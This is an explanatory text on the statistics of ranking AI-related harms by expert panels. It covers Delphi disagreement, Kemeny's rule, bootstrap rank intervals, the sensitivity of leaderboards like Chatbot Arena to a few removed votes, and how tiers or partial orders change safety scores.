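Discussion can resolve a dispute that comes from a misunderstanding. For example, two experts may discover that one had pictured an hour-long blackout and the other a month-long one. The anonymity of a Delphi study helps because a junior member doesn't have to contradict a famous one in public.

But experts may also move towards the majority because they can see how the others voted. If a panel splits 7–3 on all three pairs, u is 0.07. If two of the three dissenters then switch sides, u rises to 0.60, whether a good argument changed their minds or they just didn't want to stand out. An organiser can reduce this pressure by showing the reasons before the vote totals, and can ask anyone who changes an answer which reason persuaded them. The organiser should also keep the first-round answers, which the experts gave before they saw anyone else's.

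If the experts are still split into camps after discussion, more rounds of the same kind may not help. Saeri and colleagues suggest adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what would settle the question. This is more promising for a dispute about whether health agencies could contain a pathogen than for one about the value of honest elections.

### Should the camps be merged?

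One reason to merge rankings is that an organisation often has to act on a single order. Aiyer and Shao target the average over the whole population, so every person's view counts. Publishing a separate ranking for each camp could let officials pick whichever one suits them. Merging also helps when experts are estimating the same facts, because their independent errors partly cancel out.

The argument against merging the experts' rankings is that the merged order may represent none of them. The two camps of five would produce a three-way tie, although all ten experts think the harms differ greatly. *PluriHarms* argues against "one-size-fits-all" safety and finds that personalised models predict people's harm judgements better. A chatbot might be able to adapt to its user's values, but an incident team needs a single order because it can open only one case first.

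Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the right way to handle disagreement depends on its cause, and that a more flexible noise model doesn't remove the need to identify that cause. Answers from people with no real opinion should count for little, a misread question needs rewriting, and genuine differences in values should remain visible. This seems better than always merging answers or never merging them, although some experts will have more than one reason for their answers.

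When the camps disagree about values, a merged order depends on how many members of each camp the organiser happened to recruit. Replacing one expert who ranks the harms C, B, A with one who ranks them A, B, C turns the three-way tie into a 6–4 majority on every pair. The pathogen release then comes first, although nobody has learned anything new about the harms.

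## How stable is the final order, and what should be published?

A panel's final order can depend on one or two of its members. Kemeny's rule picks the order that contradicts the fewest comparisons. Under this rule, the nine-expert panel ranks the pathogen release (A) first, the grid attack (B) second and the election disinformation (C) last. If two of the four experts who chose that order leave, A falls from first to last.

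| Experts who leave | A against B | B against C | C against A | Kemeny's rule | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6–3 | 7–2 | 5–4 | A, B, C | A and B tie, then C |
| One of the four who rank A, B, C | 5–3 | 6–2 | 5–3 | A, B, C ties with B, C, A | B, A, C |
| Two of those four | 4–3 | 5–2 | 5–2 | B, C, A | B, C, A |
| One of the three who rank B, C, A | 6–2 | 6–2 | 4–4 | A, B, C | A, B, C |
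| One of the two who rank C, A, B | 5–3 | 7–1 | 4–4 | A, B, C | B, A, C |

The order also depends on the list: dropping B puts C above A under both methods.

Chance plays a large part in who ends up on a panel. For the Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues invited 826 experts through channels they could track, and 163 of them completed the survey, but a slightly different group could easily have responded.

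### Resampling whole experts

Leaving out each expert in turn shows who matters most, but not how likely a different order is. The bootstrap, a standard statistical method, estimates this by building new panels from the real one:

1. Draw nine experts at random from the panel, putting each one back before the next draw. Some experts will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Take all the answers of every expert drawn, and rank the harms again.
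3. Repeat this a few thousand times, recording each harm's position and the result of each majority vote.

For the nine-expert panel, Kemeny's rule gives the order A, B, C in just over half of the resampled panels, B, C, A in a quarter and C, A, B in 8%. The rest are ties. Because the experts hold only these three orders, the rule always returns the most common one, which varies from one resampled panel to the next.

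A 95% rank interval covers the positions that a harm takes in the middle 95% of resampled panels. All three intervals here run from first to last, but the majority votes differ in how stable they are. Most experts judge B worse than C in 97% of resampled panels, A worse than B in 86%, and C worse than A in only 63%.

The organiser has to resample all of an expert's answers together because one person's answers are related. Suppose half of a ten-expert panel ranks a harm first out of 24 and the other half ranks it last. Resampling the 230 answers about that harm one by one gives its number of wins a standard error of about 8. Resampling whole experts, each of whom contributes either 23 wins or none, gives about 36. Resampling single answers would make the harm's position look nearly five times as precise as it is.

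Even the correct version can't add an opinion that nobody on the panel holds. If all nine experts come from the same field, their order may look stable only because the panel included nobody who would have disagreed.

### Intervals for scores and for ranks

An interval for a harm's severity score doesn't show how uncertain its rank is. If many harms have similar scores, each score can be quite precise while the ranks remain almost unknown.

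One way to turn score intervals into ranks comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two AI systems' answers. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, give the rule:

rank of an item = 1 + the number of items whose whole interval lies above its own

Letting items share a rank is sensible when the data can't separate them, but it can give odd results. Suppose three harms have score intervals of 6 to 10, 4 to 7 and 1 to 5. The first two share first place and the third comes second, although the middle interval overlaps the other two equally.

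The rule is also conservative for individual pairs. Two 95% intervals of equal width stop overlapping only when the scores are about 3.9 standard errors apart, but a gap of 2.8 standard errors is statistically significant if the estimates are independent. Counting how often one harm ranks above the other in the resampled panels is a better test.

### The fewest answers that change the top

Resampling shows what usually happens when the panel changes. Huang and colleagues instead look for the worst case, the smallest set of answers whose removal would put a different item first. Their method has four steps:

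1. Fit a Bradley–Terry model to all the answers, and pair the top item with its closest rival.
2. Estimate how much the gap between the two scores would shrink without each answer.
3. Remove the answers with the largest effect, up to a chosen limit.
4. Fit the model again and check whether the rival has overtaken the leader. If not, try the next rival.

The estimates in the second step save a great deal of work, because there are about 1.65 billion ways to remove two votes from a leaderboard with 57,477. The last step refits the model, so any reversal it finds is real, but the method can miss a smaller set of votes whose removal would also cause a reversal.

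In a historical set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview into first place, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. In those two votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to far weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing three votes changed which models were in the top five. In a set of 109,892 basketball games, removing 17 games changed which team ranked first.

The most stable ranking came from MT-bench, which used expert judges and 80 carefully designed questions. Changing its top model required removing 92 of 3,355 judgements, or 2.7%. Huang and colleagues think the experts and the questions probably explain this stability. That would be encouraging for severity panels, but MT-bench compared only six models, so larger gaps between them may also have helped.

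A worst case can be very unlikely. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, the top model stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. On every other dataset, it stayed the same in all 100. They also repeated the worst-case search on ranks based on confidence intervals, where changing the top group took 29 Chatbot Arena votes, still only 0.05% of the total.

On the nine-expert panel, removing two of the 27 answers is enough to produce a tie for first place under Kemeny's rule, and removing three puts A last. For a severity panel, removing whole experts makes more sense than removing individual answers. There are only 45 ways to remove one or two experts from nine, so the organiser can try them all.

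The organiser should then read the influential experts' reasons. A reversed answer or a misread description needs correcting, but an expert whose vote is decisive isn't necessarily wrong.

### Near ties in the Delphi study

The mean severities of the top five risks in the Delphi study differ by at most 0.05 points, and the top three are tied. The number of experts who claimed knowledge of each risk ranged from 68 for competitive dynamics to 120 for dangerous capabilities. False information, in fifth place, had 71 such experts.

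By a rough calculation, a gap of 0.05 means little with groups of this size. If the experts on dangerous capabilities and those on false information were independent groups, the gap between the two risks would be statistically significant only if individual experts' means had a standard deviation below about 0.17. An expert who moves 10 of their 100 points from "substantial" to "catastrophic" raises their mean by 0.2. Saeri and colleagues report sharp disagreement about the chance of catastrophe, so the real standard deviation is almost certainly much larger than 0.17.

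Saeri and colleagues plot 95% intervals for mean severity in their supplement, but their main table gives only the means. Their data are public, so other researchers can resample the experts and calculate rank intervals. For these five risks, the intervals would probably run at least from first to fifth.

Sorting by the chance of catastrophe changes which harms are in the top five, as well as their order. AI misalignment isn't in the top five by mean, but it has about a 17% chance of catastrophe, so it would replace false information.

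All five published 95% intervals for catastrophe include the range from 17% to 18%, but the risks could still differ. If the groups were independent, the 8.7-point gap between dangerous capabilities and false information would be about 2.6 standard errors. This is only moderate evidence of a difference, because the gap is the largest of ten pairwise gaps, and the largest of ten will often look impressive by chance.

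Summaries of the study give different shortlists of these nearly tied risks. The paper's executive summary lists four of the five as the highest-severity risks and leaves out competitive dynamics, which ties for first. A headline on the MIT AI Risk Repository's page lists dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics and weaponisation, with a gap of 0.02 between them and the next risk. MIT's *AI Priority Risk View* sorts the risks by the chance of catastrophe unless the reader switches to mean severity.

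The ranking of top concerns is also close. Of the 272 experts, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, while 21.6% chose each of the risks in fourth and fifth place. That 5.2-point lead has a margin of error of about 7 or 8 points.

Overreliance ranks much higher on that list than it does by mean severity. Resampling wouldn't reveal this conflict, because both lists could be stable. They rank harms by different criteria, and an organisation has to decide which one matters to it. MIT's *Severity & Concern* page shows severity, likelihood and concern separately, which seems better than combining them into one ranking.

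The rating scale could also make the order unstable. According to MIT FutureTech, when a risk could cause several types of harm, experts had to use the highest severity level that applied. A single type of harm, such as financial loss, could therefore decide a rating. A panel using such a scale should also check how the order changes when it leaves out each type of harm in turn.

### Swapping severity levels

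*AI Harmonics* reports that its ranking of nine harm categories hardly changed when the researchers altered the severity levels it was based on. These levels are assigned to the groups of people affected, not to the harms, so a category scores highly if its incidents mostly affect groups with high levels.

The researchers randomly swapped neighbouring groups, making one, two or five swaps at a time. The rank correlations between the resulting category orders ranged from 0.97 to 1.00.

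The formula explains much of this stability. With nine groups, it simplifies to

score = (average level of the affected groups − 0.5) / 9

Swapping two neighbouring groups changes a category's score by a ninth of the difference between their shares of that category's incidents. If one group accounts for 20% and the other for 10%, the score moves by 0.011. The categories' scores range from 0.51 for financial and business harms to 0.85 for political and economic harms, so a few small swaps can't change the top or bottom of the list much. The researchers also averaged the scores over many random versions, which can hide reversals in individual versions.

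A larger disagreement about the order of the groups would change the ranking of the categories substantially. Reversing the group order changes every score s to 1 − s, which reverses the ranking. *AI Harmonics* calculates that political and economic harms could score from 0.13 to 0.86, depending on the order of the groups, while financial and business harms always score between 0.35 and 0.67. Some orders would therefore put the top category below the bottom one.

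The test shows that the ranking is stable under small changes to the order of the groups, which the researchers call illustrative. It doesn't show whether experts agree about which groups matter most, or whether they would rank the harms the same way if they compared them directly.

The researchers also deleted some of the 816 annotations at random. The ranking stayed stable with up to 20% deleted, and political and economic harms stayed on top even with 80% deleted. This suggests the dataset is large enough to identify the top category. But they deleted individual annotations rather than all of one annotator's, so the test doesn't show how much the result depends on any one annotator.

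### Drawing tiers

An unstable order can still contain reliable information. If the organiser publishes a total order, a rank interval beside each harm will show readers which positions they can trust. For the nine-expert panel, the intervals would show that no position is reliable.

Tiers make the uncertainty harder to overlook. Suppose a larger panel compares five harms, and the organiser resamples its members. Each cell in this invented table gives the share of resampled panels in which a majority judges the row's harm worse than the column's.

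| | Blackout | Election | Theft | Outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | 99% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Month-long city blackout | – | 70% | 97% | 99% |
| Rigged local election | | – | 80% | 98% |
| Theft of a million medical records | | | – | 96% |
| Day-long outage of an online shop | | | | – |

The organiser can draw the tiers as follows:

1. Choose a level of support, such as 95%, before looking at the results.
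2. List the harms in the order given by Kemeny's rule.
3. Draw a line below a harm only if every harm above the line is worse than every harm below it in at least 95% of the resampled panels.
4. Put all the harms between two lines in the same tier.
5. Leave out each harm in turn, repeat the procedure and report any lines that appear or disappear.

In the example, the epidemic and the shop outage each have their own tier. The blackout, the election and the theft share the middle tier because the panel doesn't clearly separate the election from either of its neighbours. A weakness of this grouping is that the blackout and the theft would be in separate tiers if the organiser left out the election.

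This procedure also works when the majorities form a cycle. A well-supported cycle always stays within one tier, since a line through it would leave at least one harm below the line that beats a harm above it. (NIST's 16 tiers of software flaws came from a different rule, which turned split votes into ties.)

A 95% level is too lenient for a long list. If 24 harms were all equally severe, roughly 28 of the 276 pairs would pass it by chance. The organiser can choose a stricter level or recruit more experts.

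Tiers based on a round number are less secure. Saeri and colleagues single out 18 risks using a 10% chance of catastrophe, which they describe as a reference level, not an objective threshold. They warn that small changes to the definitions on their scale could move individual risks across the 10% level.

### Partial orders and separate orders

A partial order keeps some information that tiers lose. In the five-harm example, it would rank the blackout above the theft, an ordering with 97% support, but leave the election unranked against either. The organiser can publish it as a diagram with an arrow for each well-supported pair, and should include a note that a missing arrow doesn't mean a tie.

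For the nine-expert panel, only the arrow from the grid attack to the disinformation passes the 95% level. The pathogen release remains unranked, which is reasonable because four experts put it first and three put it last.

If the organiser knows that the experts fall into camps, publishing an order for each camp explains the disagreement better than a missing arrow does. The report should give the size of each camp and the reasons for its order. Members of very small camps may need their anonymity protected, because colleagues could easily work out which two experts gave the order C, A, B.

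### Effects on a safety score

How the ranking is published can change which AI system looks safer. Suppose two systems each answer 100 test questions about each harm on the nine-expert list. System 1 gives dangerous answers to 10 questions about harm A, 20 about B and 30 about C. System 2 gives dangerous answers to 30, 20 and 10. The test multiplies each count by the harm's weight and adds the results. A lower score is better.

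| Published result | Weights for A, B and C | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order A, B, C | 3, 2, 1 | 100 | 140 |
| Order B, C, A | 1, 3, 2 | 130 | 110 |
| One tier | 1, 1, 1 | 60 | 60 |

System 1 looks safer under the full panel's order, but System 2 looks safer if two experts leave and the order becomes B, C, A. Whatever the weights are, the difference between the systems is 20 times the difference between the weights of C and A, so the comparison depends entirely on how the panel ranks C and A, the pair with its closest vote.

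A partial order is consistent with many sets of weights, so the organiser can check whether one system scores better under all of them. Neither system does here, because the partial order doesn't settle whether A or C should weigh more. A system that gave fewer dangerous answers about every harm would score better under any positive weights.

If each camp has its own order, each camp also has its own score. The harms that a camp ranks first, second and third get weights of 3, 2 and 1. With these weights, the camp of four experts favours System 1, while the other two camps, with five experts in total, favour System 2.

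Tiers don't remove the problem for harms close to a boundary. Moving an item from the moderate tier to the severe tier triples its weight in the NOHARM test of medical advice and increases it by half in the HALF fairness test. Test designers should recalculate the scores with each borderline item moved to the neighbouring tier, and report whether the ranking of the AI systems changes.

### Triage and the case for a total order

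Suppose incidents of all three types reach an emergency team at the same time. Under the total order, the team starts with A. Under the partial order, it knows only to handle B before C. A single tier gives no guidance, so the team needs another rule, such as starting with whichever harm is growing fastest. With separate orders, somebody has to decide which camp's order to follow.

Without a published order, the team still has to choose which case to handle first, and it will probably start with whichever arrived first or has the most insistent advocate. A fixed order is more predictable, and outsiders can criticise it before an emergency. If the harms really are about equally severe, even an arbitrary order does little damage. The risk is greater when the experts hold opposite views, because at least one group will consider the chosen order a serious mistake.

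A total order is harder to justify when an organisation can divide its resources. If it splits $60 million among three harms in the ratio 3:2:1, harm A gets $30 million under the order A, B, C but only $10 million under B, C, A. Giving each harm $20 million limits the mistake if either order is wrong.

An organisation may not need to rank the whole list. Saeri and colleagues asked experts to choose up to three top concerns because ranking all 24 risks would be tiring and the lower ranks unreliable. They also thought a short list suited officials choosing among competing priorities.

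When a team needs a complete order, the organisation should publish the tiers as the panel's finding and the order within each tier as its own working rule. It should state the tie-breaker in advance. One possible tie-breaker is how easily each harm can be reduced. Saeri and colleagues suggest that a moderate risk with an easy fix may call for a different approach from a catastrophic risk that nobody knows how to reduce.
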